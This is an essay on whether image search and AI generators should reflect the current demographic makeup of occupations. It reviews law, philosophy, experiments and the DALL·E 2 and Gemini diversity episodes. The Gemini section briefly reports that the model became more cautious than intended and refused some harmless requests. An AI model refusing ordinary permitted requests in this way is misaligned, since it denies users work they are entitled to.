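Both the mirror and the perfect program use existing conditions as the baseline for measuring interference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticised this habit in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987). In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers' working hours. On Sunstein's reading, the judges thought the state stayed neutral if it left wages and hours to the market, and took sides if it intervened. They overlooked that the market itself rested on law, since courts enforced the rules of property and contract that gave employers and bakers their bargaining power.

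Sunstein contrasted this with a 1937 case in which the court upheld a minimum wage for women and described the absence of one as a subsidy to exploitative employers. The two courts faced similar economic facts, but the later one used a different baseline. Sunstein concluded that existing distributions are partly the product of law, and that a government that preserves them is making a choice that needs a defence.

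Similarly, under the reflection claim, an output counts as an intervention only if it departs from the makeup of the present workforce. But if law and custom kept women out of management for generations, their present share of management jobs is partly the result of earlier interventions, and calling that share the neutral starting point ignores them.

The comparison is limited because Sunstein was writing about a state that had made and enforced the rules he discussed, whereas Google did not create the market for chief executives. A company might reasonably say that it bears less responsibility for the workforce than a government does. This affects how much it owes to the people who were excluded, but it still needs a reason to use the present share as its baseline. Sunstein's argument also doesn't establish which other share would be better.

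### Describing without endorsing

A defender can accept this history and still argue that describing a distribution does not endorse it. People who campaign against discrimination, for example, often publish figures that show inequality. Mayson mentions legal philosopher Deborah Hellman's related distinction between algorithms that guide what we believe and algorithms that guide what we do. Four cases about women in engineering show how far this defence holds.

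If someone asks a chatbot what proportion of American engineers are women, the right answer is 15%. An answer of 50% would be false, however unjust the causes of the real figure, and it would deprive the user of evidence about the injustice.

Now suppose someone searches for images of "engineer" and gets 20 pictures, three of them of women. The proportion is the same, but the page doesn't state that 15% of engineers are women, and the user may only want an illustration for a leaflet. If the operator labelled the pictures as a sample of the current American workforce, the pictures would describe that workforce, and the reply would work almost as well as it does for the statistic. Without a label, the operator has chosen pictures for someone who didn't ask about proportions. The operator hasn't endorsed the share of women, but still needs a reason for using that share to choose the pictures.

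Suppose equal numbers of girls and boys with the same marks and interests ask a career advice program what to study, and it recommends engineering to 15 girls for every 85 boys. Its recommendations exactly match the sex ratio among working engineers, yet many girls receive different advice from boys who gave the same answers. The program treats that ratio as a reason to steer a particular girl away from engineering. Justifying this requires a further premise, such as that people do better in jobs where their own sex is common. That premise might be partly true if women in engineering face hostility, but an adviser should tell the girl about the hostility and let her decide.

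A hiring score can be the hardest case because it may be both accurate and relevant. Suppose women leave a firm's engineering jobs sooner than men because managers there treat them badly. A model that predicts how long applicants will stay would correctly score women lower, but the score reflects conditions at the firm. If the firm uses the score to reject women, they lose jobs because of how the firm treated their predecessors. The firm could use the same forecast to find and replace the managers, the kind of response Mayson recommends. The reply defends the forecast but not the rejections, and software that automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off makes the forecast and acts on it in one step.

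### Accurate averages and individual people

The woman who applies to that firm might have stayed for 20 years. Economists call it statistical discrimination when someone uses a group's average to judge an individual because better information is scarce. Edmund Phelps gave an early model of it in *The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (1972). His employer has no dislike of any group and only wants to predict how productive each applicant will be from an imperfect test. The best estimate is

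estimate = *r* × test score + (1 − *r*) × group average,

where *r* is the test's reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in productivity. The less reliable the test, the more weight the group average gets.

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and two groups average 60 and 50. Two applicants, one from each group, both score 70. The employer estimates the first applicant's productivity at 65 and the second's at 60. The estimates are correct as averages, because people from the second group who score 70 are less productive on average than people from the first group with the same score. An employer who ignored the groups would predict less accurately.

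Phelps also showed that applicants with the same score can get different estimates even when their groups have the same average. If both averages are 50 but the test has a reliability of 0.8 for one group and 0.4 for the other, applicants who score 70 get estimates of 66 and 58, while applicants who score 30 get estimates of 34 and 42. A test that is more reliable for one group therefore harms the strongest members of the other group and helps its weakest.

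Even without prejudice or false data, an applicant who did well despite bad schools gets a lower estimate than a rival with the same score, because other people from those schools did badly. Hellman has argued for a general duty not to compound injustice by making an earlier wrong a reason for a further disadvantage. The duty can't be absolute, as the surgeon example shows, but it explains why accuracy may not satisfy the applicant.

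Courts have faced the same problem with pensions and insurance. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court considered a pension plan that took 14.84% more from women's pay than from men's. The court accepted that women live longer on average, and so draw their pensions for longer, but still ruled that the higher contributions broke the law against sex discrimination in employment. It reasoned that the law protects individuals, and that many women do not live as long as the average man. Those women would have paid more throughout their careers without receiving anything extra in return.

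The department objected that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The court answered that insurance always makes people at low risk subsidise people at high risk. Plans commonly charge fit and unfit workers the same, and the court said only habit makes that subsidy seem fairer than one from men to women. This is close to Sunstein's point about baselines. Chief Justice Burger disagreed with this part of the ruling. He thought sex was a reasonable basis for contributions because it stood in for all the unknown causes, biological or cultural, of women's longer lives.

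The European Union's highest court reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). A 2004 directive had banned differences between men's and women's insurance premiums, but it let member states make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The court struck down that provision with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned more narrowly than the American court, holding that an exception with no time limit defeated the directive's own aim of equal treatment. Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the court, had gone further, arguing that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for habits and circumstances that are harder to measure.

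Neither ruling banned group averages in general. The European Commission's guidelines on *Test-Achats* let motor insurers keep charging more for powerful engines, even if men drive more of the cars that have them. Insurers could also still use age. The statistics for age and sex may be equally good, so accuracy can't explain why the two are treated differently. Legislators and judges made a moral and political decision that people should not pay for the average behaviour of their sex. An insurer that used sex because it predicted claims also had to assume that this use was acceptable. The rulings don't prove that assumption wrong, but they do show that accurate figures didn't settle whether it was right.

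### The costs of ignoring base rates

Some philosophers have asked whether a belief can be morally wrong in itself, before anyone acts on it. Tamar Szabó Gendler's *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011) begins with a story about the historian John Hope Franklin. In 1995, on the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom, Franklin hosted a dinner at his club in Washington, where a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men she had met in clubs like it had probably been staff.

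Gendler argues that people who reject racism but live in a society shaped by it face a dilemma. If they take in the statistical facts about race, those facts will contribute to associations that distort their judgement and take effort to control. If they refuse to take in the facts, they ignore base rates and reason badly. She cites experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues on setting premiums for fire insurance. Politically liberal participants accepted higher premiums for riskier neighbourhoods, but were much less willing to do so when they read that those neighbourhoods were mostly Black. Gendler's point is that in an unjust society both options hinder a person who wants to know the truth. She doesn't recommend that people act on racial averages.

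Franklin's case also shows that a base rate can matter little once better evidence is available. By his account, all of the club's attendants wore uniforms, and he did not. A man without a uniform was almost certainly not an attendant, however many of the Black men in the building worked there, so the woman reasoned badly even by purely statistical standards.

Rima Basu's *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019) describes a waiter who has good evidence that Black diners tip less than white diners on average. When a Black customer sits down, the waiter concludes that the customer will tip badly, and he does. Basu argues that the waiter has wronged him anyway, since we care about what people believe of us as well as how they treat us. In a society shaped by racism, the evidence may favour racist beliefs, so following it isn't always a sufficient excuse. She holds that belief is subject to moral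 norms as well as epistemic ones. One way to develop this idea is to require stronger evidence when a belief could wrong someone, which extends the argument about inductive risk from decisions to beliefs.

A common objection is that we can't choose our beliefs, and that only evidence can make a belief reasonable. Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), argues that cases like the waiter's don't require moral norms for belief. An average shows at most that the customer is more likely than others to leave a small tip. It doesn't justify concluding that he will, just as the long odds against a lottery ticket don't justify believing outright that it has lost. If so, the waiter has already gone beyond his evidence.

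Gardiner's point removes some of the conflict between Gendler and Basu, because a person can keep a base rate in mind as a probability without drawing a conclusion about the individual. Some conflict remains, because the customer might still resent a waiter who thinks him 60% likely to tip badly and gives him worse service as a result.

Software presumably has no beliefs that could wrong anyone, so Basu's argument applies most directly to the people who read its outputs. The form of the output and the reader's workload both affect how easily they can avoid the waiter's mistake. A recruiter who reads that an applicant has a 40% chance of leaving within a year can check the applicant's own history before forming an opinion. A recruiter who sees only the words "high risk", or who has 500 applications to read by Friday, will find it much harder to judge the applicant separately from the group's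 average.

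## How outputs change beliefs and the shares themselves

A weather forecast can be purely descriptive because it has no effect on the weather. But if pictures of chief executives influence which careers people choose or whom they hire, they may change the share of women that they supposedly only reflect. Experiments have tested whether outputs change beliefs, but there is much less evidence on whether those beliefs affect decisions and, in turn, the share of women.

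### One page of pictures

Kay and colleagues ended their study of Google's image results with an experiment on beliefs. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to estimate the percentage of women in various jobs. To disguise the purpose, they also asked about each job's prestige, growth and usual level of education. Two weeks later, the same people saw a page of eight search results for a job, with a mix of men and women chosen by the researchers, and answered the questions again.

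Their first estimates were already good. The real shares accounted for about 72% of the variation in them. The second estimates followed the equation

second estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 × first estimate + 0.070 × women's share of the page.

The page therefore had a weight of about 7%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 12%. The paper also describes this as a shift of about 7% in people's estimates, but an estimate would move by seven percentage points only if a page of eight women replaced a page of eight men. By this equation, increasing women's share of Google's 2013 results for "CEO" from 11% to the BLS figure of 27% would have raised a viewer's estimate by about one percentage point.

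That effect came from one short exposure. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory, which comes from research on television and holds that repeated portrayals gradually shape what viewers believe about the world. Years of search results might therefore change beliefs much more than one page does. The experiment can't confirm this. Participants also answered right after seeing the page, so it can't show how long the small effect lasted.

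Some of the pages matched the BLS share, but the analysis fitted a single weight to all of them, so it didn't test matching pages separately. If the weight is the same for every page, matching pages also influence people, by pulling their estimates towards the real share.

### Unfamiliar jobs and hiring choices

Most people have a fair idea of who works as a nurse or a plumber, which limits how far pictures can change their minds. In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) avoided this problem by using jobs that most Americans don't know, such as peruker (wigmaker) and lapidary (gem cutter).

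They first audited Google Images in 37 countries, using local internet connections to search for "person" in each country's main language and counting the men and women in the first 100 results. Men's share was higher in countries that scored worse on the Global Gender Gap Index, which covers women's position in the economy, education, health and politics. A second audit, of 52 countries, gave a similar result, with inequality accounting for about a quarter of the variation in men's share between countries.

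Results ranged from about 90% men in Hungary and Turkey to about 30% in Belgium. The searches reflected how unequal each society was, but they didn't reproduce the base rate for "person", since men make up close to half the population in almost every country.

In the main experiment, 130 Americans looked at pages of results for four unfamiliar jobs. Some pages had nine men for every woman, as in Hungary, and others had equal numbers, as in Iceland. Beforehand, participants tended to think a person in any of these jobs was more likely to be a man. Afterwards, they said a woman was more likely 31% of the time for jobs with mostly male pages and 58% of the time for jobs with balanced pages. They then saw photographs of a male and a female applicant and chose one to hire. They were about 24 percentage points more likely to choose the woman if the page had been balanced. In two further experiments,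 with 137 and 128 people, pages that were 70% women shifted expectations towards women. In the second of these, hiring choices shifted the same way.

Vlasceanu and Amodio estimate that about two-thirds of the effect on hiring came through the change in whom participants saw as typical. That estimate deserves some caution because participants answered the questions one after another and may have wanted to be consistent. They also chose between photographs, with nothing at stake.

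The experiment tested neither matching nor exaggeration in the usual sense, because the nine-to-one ratio came from searches for "person" and nobody compared it with the real proportion of men among wigmakers. The experiment shows that pictures can have a large effect when people have little else to go on, which differs from seeing accurate pictures of a familiar job.

Pictures may also affect who wants a job. Metaxa and colleagues (2021), in *An Image of Society*, compared image results with the American workforce of 2020. They estimated that women would make up 42% of the people pictured for a job in which they are half the workers, and that people of colour would make up 16% for a job in which they are 22%. The under-representation of women had hardly decreased since Kay and colleagues' study.

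Metaxa and colleagues then showed people results with different proportions of women and people of colour, and asked about their impressions of the occupation and their sense of belonging in it. Both proportions affected how people experienced the results, as did participants' own race and gender. The experiment tested how responses changed with the mix, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a page that matches the workforce. Feeling that one belongs in a job is plausibly a step towards applying for it, but people can feel that they belong without applying.

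### Real searches

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, studied what happens when people use Google itself. They first found that, across 685 occupations, men's average share was 54% in official BLS data and 57.5% in Google's images, while text from Google News leaned towards neither sex.

The experiment involved 423 people from a nationally representative American sample. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations and uploaded a picture for each. Another searched Google News for the same occupations and uploaded written descriptions. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Everyone rated each occupation on a scale from −1 (associated with women) to 1 (associated with men).

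Ratings in the image group were further from the midpoint than in either of the other groups, by 0.06 on average, or 3% of the length of the scale. For some jobs the difference was much larger. The average rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group. The image group also showed a stronger automatic association of men with science and women with the liberal arts than the control group did, and still did three days later. But the difference between the image and text groups on this measure was not statistically significant, and Guilbeault and colleagues treat the results for automatic associations as only suggestive.

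Participants saw real Google results, which in the earlier audit had been somewhat more male than the workforce. No group saw results that matched the workforce. The experiment also measured the strength of associations, not their accuracy, so someone whose rating of "model" moved from −0.32 to −0.62 may have ended up closer to the truth.

A sentence about a doctor can leave out the doctor's sex, but a photograph usually can't. Even if a page of images matched the base rates perfectly, someone who needed one picture for a leaflet would probably still end up with a picture of either a man or a woman.

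A 2025 study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, on the ages of men and women in online images, included a similar experiment with 459 people. Looking up images of occupations strengthened participants' tendency to think of women as younger than men and affected their hiring preferences. The age gap in the images was again larger than in the census.

### Parliaments, generated faces and moving dots

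Parliaments are useful for studying reflection because official records give the exact number of women in them. Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women's Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, searched for images of people in 84 legislative chambers in 56 countries. Women averaged about 29% of the people pictured in results for lower or single chambers, close to their 26.7% share of parliamentary seats worldwide. The match was worse for individual chambers, and Google showed significantly too few women for 20 and too many for 21.

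The experiments used more extreme pages. In one, 607 Americans and Britons saw results for the House of Representatives or the House of Commons, depending on their country. The pages had either equal numbers of men and women or nine men for every woman. Participants estimated women's share of the chamber before and after seeing the results, and the two kinds of page moved their estimates about 11 points apart. A further experiment, with 781 Americans who had not given an earlier estimate that could anchor them, produced almost the same difference.

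A 40-point difference between pages produced an 11-point difference in estimates, which is more than a quarter as large, compared with 7% in Kay and colleagues' experiment. The effect may have been larger because people know less about legislatures than about jobs, or because participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on the page, which made it more memorable.

Neither page showed women's real share of seats. People who saw mostly men underestimated that share by about 11 points. Those who saw equal numbers of men and women were almost exactly right on average, although women held well under half the seats in both chambers. An inaccurate page can still leave people with accurate beliefs, because people combine what they see with what they already think. Rohrbach and colleagues had no group that saw the real proportion, so their experiments can't show whether a matching page would have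 done as well.

They also found that people who came away with lower estimates rated women as less electable, though the indirect effect was small (0.17 on a scale from −5 to +5). This matters because some voters who have no objection to a woman candidate don't support her because they expect others not to, which political scientists call strategic discrimination. An accurate impression that women hold few seats could encourage the same calculation. If so, an output that matches women's actual share of seats would help preserve that share without misleading anyone.

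Generated pictures have similar effects on estimates. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) showed people six faces of accountants, tailors or mathematical scientists, made with versions of Stable Diffusion. People saw either six men or three men and three women, then estimated men's share of the job in the United States. Compared with people who saw no pictures, those who saw only men gave higher estimates and those who saw the balanced set gave lower ones. Telling people that the pictures came from AI rather than an artist made no significant difference. In a similar test of race, six white faces didn't significantly raise estimates of the white share of a job, but a racially mixed set lowered them.

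AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as less biased, but they compared them with estimates from people who had seen no pictures, not with labour statistics. They gave each group an equal share of the balanced set rather than matching any workforce.

The most direct comparison of accurate and skewed outputs comes from a task unrelated to demographic groups. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot had 120 people estimate what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. After each estimate, participants saw an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, and another overstated the percentage by about 25 points on average.

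Participants' estimates were 0.6 points too high on average before they saw any algorithm's output, and 2.7 points too high during 30 rounds with the skewed algorithm. With the accurate one, the typical size of their errors fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. They gave their own estimate first in every round, so they weren't copying the answer. The two-point shift was about 8% of the skewed algorithm's error, similar to the weight that Kay and colleagues found for a page of pictures. In a follow-up with 50 people and five times as many rounds, participants' bias averaged 5 points and grew over the rounds, which is some evidence that short experiments understate the effect of repeated exposure.

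Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the skewed one, although the two effects were equally large. Defenders of matching can fairly point out that the accurate algorithm changed people only by making them better at the task. But the dots moved the same way whatever people believed about them, while beliefs about a workforce may change its makeup.

### Records that follow the patrols

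Outputs can also alter the data that a system learns from, even if the underlying facts stay the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses this problem in a program that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime, then adds whatever they find to the records.

Their model uses an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day, the program draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends a patrol to that district. If the patrol finds a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour. Suppose the two districts have equal crime rates, but past over-policing has left the urn with 70 balls for the first and 30 for the second. The first district then gets about 70% of the patrols, and so about 70% of the new finds. The urn's proportions may drift by chance, but they don't tend to move towards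 the even split that would match the crime rates.

The result is more extreme if the first district has even slightly more crime. Its share of the balls grows, which brings it more patrols and so more balls, and in the long run its share approaches 100%. The program always follows its records, and the records are full of real crimes, but they don't show how much crime each district has because they also depend on where the program sent the police.

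The remedy is to give less weight to crimes found in places that the police visit often. Let *a* and *b* be the two districts' shares of the balls, and *r* and *s* the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each. In the original urn, the chances of adding a ball for each district on a given day are *ar* and *bs*. If the program instead counts a crime found in the first district only with probability *b*, and one found in the second only with probability *a*, the chances become *abr* and *abs*. Their ratio is *r* to *s*, the true ratio of the crime rates, and the ratio of balls in the urn moves towards it however unequal the records were at the start.

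Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes that residents report weakens the loop but doesn't remove it. Their model leaves out a lot, including crimes that patrols deter and officers' own judgement. It shows how a loop can arise but doesn't measure one in any real city.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In the urn model, only the records change, but the facts can change too. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) named the general problem and developed a theory of it. A prediction is performative if using it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

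Let θ stand for a model's settings, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of people and outcomes that results once somebody puts that model to use. In ordinary machine learning, *D* is the same whatever θ is. In performative prediction it isn't, and a model θ* is *performatively stable* if

θ* = argmin over θ of E[loss(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from *D*(θ*).

In words, no other model would do better on the data that θ* has helped to produce. If the developers retrained it on those data, they would get the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data change only slightly when the model changes. If the data change a lot, retraining may never settle on one model.

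A stable model is not necessarily the best one. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss when each candidate is judged on the data that its use would produce. A developer who looks only at current data can find a stable model without learning that another would have led to better predictions or outcomes.

Suppose that 10% of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate and 20% at a higher one. A bank charges the normal rate if it predicts 10% and the higher rate if it predicts 20%. Either prediction comes true because it determines the rate, so comparing predictions with outcomes can't show which one the bank should have used. The bank can't defend the 20% forecast as simply describing its borrowers, since the higher rate caused half of the defaults.

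### A model of the share itself

The same reasoning applies to women's share of a job, if the share that people see affects who applies, who gets hired and who stays. The following model is only an illustration. Let *s* be women's present share of the job, *x* the share that people are shown and *k* the strength of the influence. Each year,

next year's share = *s* + *k*(*x* − *s*).

The share moves a fraction *k* of the way towards what people see. Suppose women start with 30% of the jobs and *k* is 0.05.

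| What the system shows | Women's share after 10 years |
|---|---|
| The current share exactly | 30.0% |
| A share half as far again from 50% (20% women at the start) | 24.4% |
| Only men, the modal output | 18.0% |

Exact matching leaves the share unchanged because *x* − *s* is zero. Exaggeration widens the gap, and as it grows, the second system shows even fewer women. In a job that starts at 70% women, the same rules would reduce men's share at the same rate.

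Old data have a different effect. Suppose that women's share of the job is already rising by one percentage point a year for other reasons, and that the system accurately shows the share from 10 years ago. If the actual rise settles at *v* points a year, the system shows a share that is 10*v* points too low, which holds the rise back by 0.05 × 10*v*. So

*v* = 1 − 0.5*v*,

which gives *v* = 0.67. The share would take 30 years to climb from 30% to 50%, instead of 20. Nobody has exaggerated anything, and every figure was once correct. An image generator that learned from photographs taken over several decades could have this effect even if the photographs had represented the workforce perfectly when they were new.

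No study has measured *k*. The 7% weight in Kay and colleagues' experiment applies to an estimate made just after seeing one page, whereas careers also depend on schools, families, employers and pay. If *k* is close to zero, all three rows of the table stay near 30%, and outputs hardly affect the workforce.

In this model, exact matching comes closest to what defenders mean by a mere reflection, because the system does not change the share. But it would preserve a share of 5% or 50% just as well as one of 30%. A close match that lasts for years is therefore no evidence that people would have chosen that share freely.

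The model also assumes that people respond in proportion to what they see. Kay and colleagues' participants could do so because they gave percentages, but Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants had to say whether a man or a woman was more likely. Someone who has seen 30% women can sensibly answer "a man" every time. If employers think in terms of a typical chief executive, they might see 30% women and hire as though the figure were 20%. The share would then begin to fall by half a percentage point a year (0.05 × 10), even though every page was accurate.

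A match may not last without maintenance, either. Guilbeault told Mother Jones' *It's True* (2025) that Google is trying to provide image search results that users are "most likely to click on". If so, users' taste for stereotypical pages affects the ranking, and the ranking affects what they expect. To keep results matching the workforce, an operator would have to offset the effect of those clicks and update the figures as the workforce changed.

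## Whether departing from real shares is more neutral

Image search results ranked by users' clicks rarely match real demographic shares, and neither do pictures from a tuned model without further adjustment. Matching those shares or departing from them in a chosen direction takes deliberate work, so someone has to decide which is worth the effort.

Kay and colleagues ended their study of image search with three possible designs and declined to recommend any of them. A search engine could exaggerate the stereotype, match the workforce, or balance the sexes. An operator could also match the resident population, guarantee each group minimum visibility, ask the user, or state openly which distribution the outputs should follow.

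### What each option costs

Exaggeration pleases users, at least at first. People in Kay and colleagues' experiment rated stereotypical pages higher, and a page full of stereotypical nurses gives more choice to someone who wants an instantly recognisable picture. Exaggeration also suits an operator who earns money from clicks. But users may come to think jobs are more segregated than they are, and some may rule out careers as a result.

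Matching the workforce helps people who want to know who does a job. Kay and colleagues thought it would do searchers little harm, because Google's results in 2013 were already close to the BLS figures, and ratings would hardly change as long as the added pictures looked professional. The image generators that researchers have audited since would need much larger corrections. Matching also does nothing for people whom employers have kept out of a job, because it shows them only as often as they hold that job.

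An equal split helps the sex that is rare in a job and anyone of that sex who might want to join. It misleads viewers who take the page for a sample of the workforce, and it leaves fewer pictures for someone who wants a typical worker. Kay and colleagues expected ratings to fall at first and perhaps recover later, as users came to see the job as more equal. They did not expect the change to lower ratings much if the pictures also portrayed the rarer sex as professionally as the other. Otherwise, an equal split of construction workers could put more sexualised caricatures on the page.

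Matching the makeup of the resident population gives almost the same result as an equal split for sex, but a very different one for race or religion. It benefits residents who might otherwise seldom appear in stories or pictures, but it doesn't show users who does the job.

A more modest aim is to show at least one member of each group without fixing any group's share. Kay and colleagues cite an argument from television research that leaving a group out can imply that its members are unimportant and powerless. Suppose one nurse in eight is a man and a page shows eight nurses picked at random. About a third of such pages (0.875⁸, or 34%) will show no men. If the operator swaps one man into each of those pages, men's average share rises from 12.5% to about 17%, which is still fairly close to their share of the workforce. The departure from real shares can grow with the number of groups, though.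 With eight racial categories and eight pictures, a minimum of one picture each is an equal split.

Asking the user works well when one is available. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, cite Google's translation of the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor*, which doesn't specify the doctor's gender. Google now offers both "he is a doctor" and "she is a doctor", so the user has to decide. This takes the user a little time, and it can't help a company that generates 10,000 customer profiles overnight. Better editing tools let users make a similar choice after the output is generated. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), users can change an image's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its other details.

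Stating the target can be combined with any of the other options. A caption such as "sample of American nurses, 2025" is easy to add, helps users interpret a page, and lets outsiders check it. But a stated target can still be a bad one, and the caption is lost once somebody copies a picture into a leaflet.

Each of these targets is even-handed in some respect. Matching the workforce gives equal weight to everyone now in the job, matching residents gives equal weight to everyone in the country, and an equal split gives equal weight to each category. An operator can't meet all three targets unless the numbers coincide, just as Phillips-Brown's newspaper couldn't be neutral both between the candidates and between the parties. Departing from real shares is therefore no more neutral in general than matching them.

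### The case for matching as the default

A defender can concede that matching isn't neutral and still argue that it is the best default. One reason is that a designer who has to match a published table can't quietly favour anybody, whereas "diverse" can mean almost anything. Xiang (2024), who heads AI ethics at Sony, raises a similar worry about synthetic training data in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* Developers who generate data instead of collecting it don't have to follow reality, so they have more room for subjective choices. Xiang compares them to an artist who sets out to draw all of humankind. The artist might vary the skin tones but give everyone the same build and a middle-class American home.

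Matching is also easy to check. Journalists and academics have audited search engines and image generators against labour statistics for a decade without needing the companies' permission. If a company promises only "a range of people", nobody outside it can tell whether it has kept the promise. And matching avoids misinforming users. People's estimates move towards what they see, so an operator who shows 50% women in a job where 15% of workers are women will probably lead some viewers to overestimate the share of women in that job.

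Any definite, published rule has the first two advantages. An equal split between men and women leaves designers less discretion than matching does, because they don't have to choose a year, a country or a definition of "chief executive". Auditors can check an equal split by counting, and they can check a target based on the resident population against a census. Matching the workforce is therefore a better rule than these only if accuracy about the workforce matters for the use in question.

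The third advantage depends even more directly on what the pictures are used for. A page of pictures misinforms people only if they treat it as evidence about who does a job, as a student comparing careers might. Someone choosing an illustration for a bedtime story isn't misled by a picture of a male nurse. Even people who treat pictures as evidence can have accurate beliefs after seeing an inaccurate page, as some of Rohrbach and colleagues' participants did.

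A defender of matching could reasonably answer that operators seldom know the purpose, and that misleading people who want facts is worse than disappointing people who want variety. But comparing these harms is a value judgement of the sort that Rudner described.

Legal risk is a further reason not to depart from real shares when a system makes decisions about people. As Xiang explains, the US Supreme Court has increasingly held that discrimination law should stop institutions from classifying people by race at all, instead of requiring them to undo past exclusion. Many technical fixes for unequal results set different thresholds or quotas for different groups, and courts might find them illegal. University admissions officers could once consider the racial make-up of a class without ever writing down how much race counted, but in an algorithm somebody has to specify that as a number. This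 risk has little bearing on pictures of nurses, since nobody gains or loses a place when the pictures change.

### DALL·E 2 and Gemini

In July 2022, OpenAI changed its image generator DALL·E 2 so that its pictures of people would better reflect "the diversity of the world's population". The change applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI reported that users were then 12 times as likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

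That figure doesn't show how close the pictures came to the target. A twelvefold rise could be from 2% of users to 24%, or from 8% to 96%, and a picture can include people of diverse backgrounds in any proportion. The target, the world's population, was also an unusual choice. About six people in ten live in Asia, so a hundred firefighters drawn to match the world would include about 60 people from Asia and 50 women. No fire service has that makeup, and OpenAI did not say why a user in Ohio or Lagos would want pictures that do. But it did name a population, which few companies have done.

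Leaving the model alone would not have given OpenAI an untouched distribution either. In a separate account of how it prepared DALL·E 2's training data, OpenAI reported that filtering had created or amplified the model's biases towards certain demographic groups, with the prompt "a ceo" as its example. The company then tried to make the filtered model no more biased than an unfiltered one. What the model had learned about chief executives therefore already depended on the filter and the attempt to offset it.

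Google's attempt went worse. In February 2024 it let its chatbot Gemini generate pictures of people, then switched the feature off within three weeks. Fortune (2024) reported that users had shared images of a Black George Washington and of racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" that produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman senator, who was white, served in 1922. The report noted that such pictures erase a real history of discrimination, so they did not help the groups they added.

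Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users live all over the world. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. But the tuning didn't account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range, such as those with a historical setting. Over time, the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

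Raghavan defended the aim but apologised for where Gemini had applied it. In 2016, Google had defended its image results by saying that they reflected the web and not its own opinions. This time, the company openly stated a preference about what users should see and gave a reason for it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was harsher. In a letter to staff that Fortune quotes, he said some responses had "shown bias", which he called unacceptable.

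The Gemini episode is evidence against applying one rule to every prompt. Showing a demographically varied group of dog walkers misleads nobody, but showing Nazi soldiers with the same variety is historically false. The episode is weaker evidence for the conclusion some critics draw from it, that companies should never depart from the demographic shares a model has learned.

### The cost in accuracy

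*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures how a blanket request for diversity changes historical pictures. The researchers used a language model to compile 756 records from Wikipedia about groups of people in historical events, noting which races or sexes took part and which predominated. Two people checked 130 records and found about 93% correct. The researchers then asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion to draw each group, first plainly and then with one of two added instructions to show diverse people, and used software to classify the faces.

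On average, the instructions lowered accuracy by 11% of its original value, and no score fell by as much as nine percentage points. DALL·E 3's accuracy about which racial groups were present fell from 64.9% to between 56% and 57%. Without the instructions, its pictures showed about 1.3 more racial groups than took part, out of a possible seven, and the instructions raised the excess to between 2.0 and 2.2. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% with one instruction and 58.6% with the other.

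The request for diversity made the pictures less accurate, but pictures made without it were also wrong about a third of the time, so removing it would not have been enough to get accurate history. Looking up the facts worked better. When a language model first retrieved passages about the event from Wikipedia and added what it found to the prompt, DALL·E 3's accuracy on racial groups rose to about 69%. This was higher than for the pictures made without the request for diversity, even though the request was still in the prompt. The test favours this method somewhat, since Wikipedia supplied both the retrieved facts and the correct answers. The method also can't help when there is no fact to retrieve, such as the sex of an unnamed nurse.

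Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in text. They sort fairness tests into three kinds. Descriptive questions concern the world as it is, such as which groups are over-represented in a job. Normative questions concern how things ought to be, such as whether employers should try harder to recruit a group. The third kind, correlation tasks, leaves open whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. Stories about invented characters and most requests for a picture of somebody at work are correlation tasks.

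They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions of the first two kinds. In half of them, the right answer treats two groups differently. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews but not to Presbyterians. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored almost perfectly on popular fairness tests but rarely reached 75% on the new measures. This may be because 32 of the 37 older tests that Wang and colleagues reviewed rewarded models for treating all groups the same.

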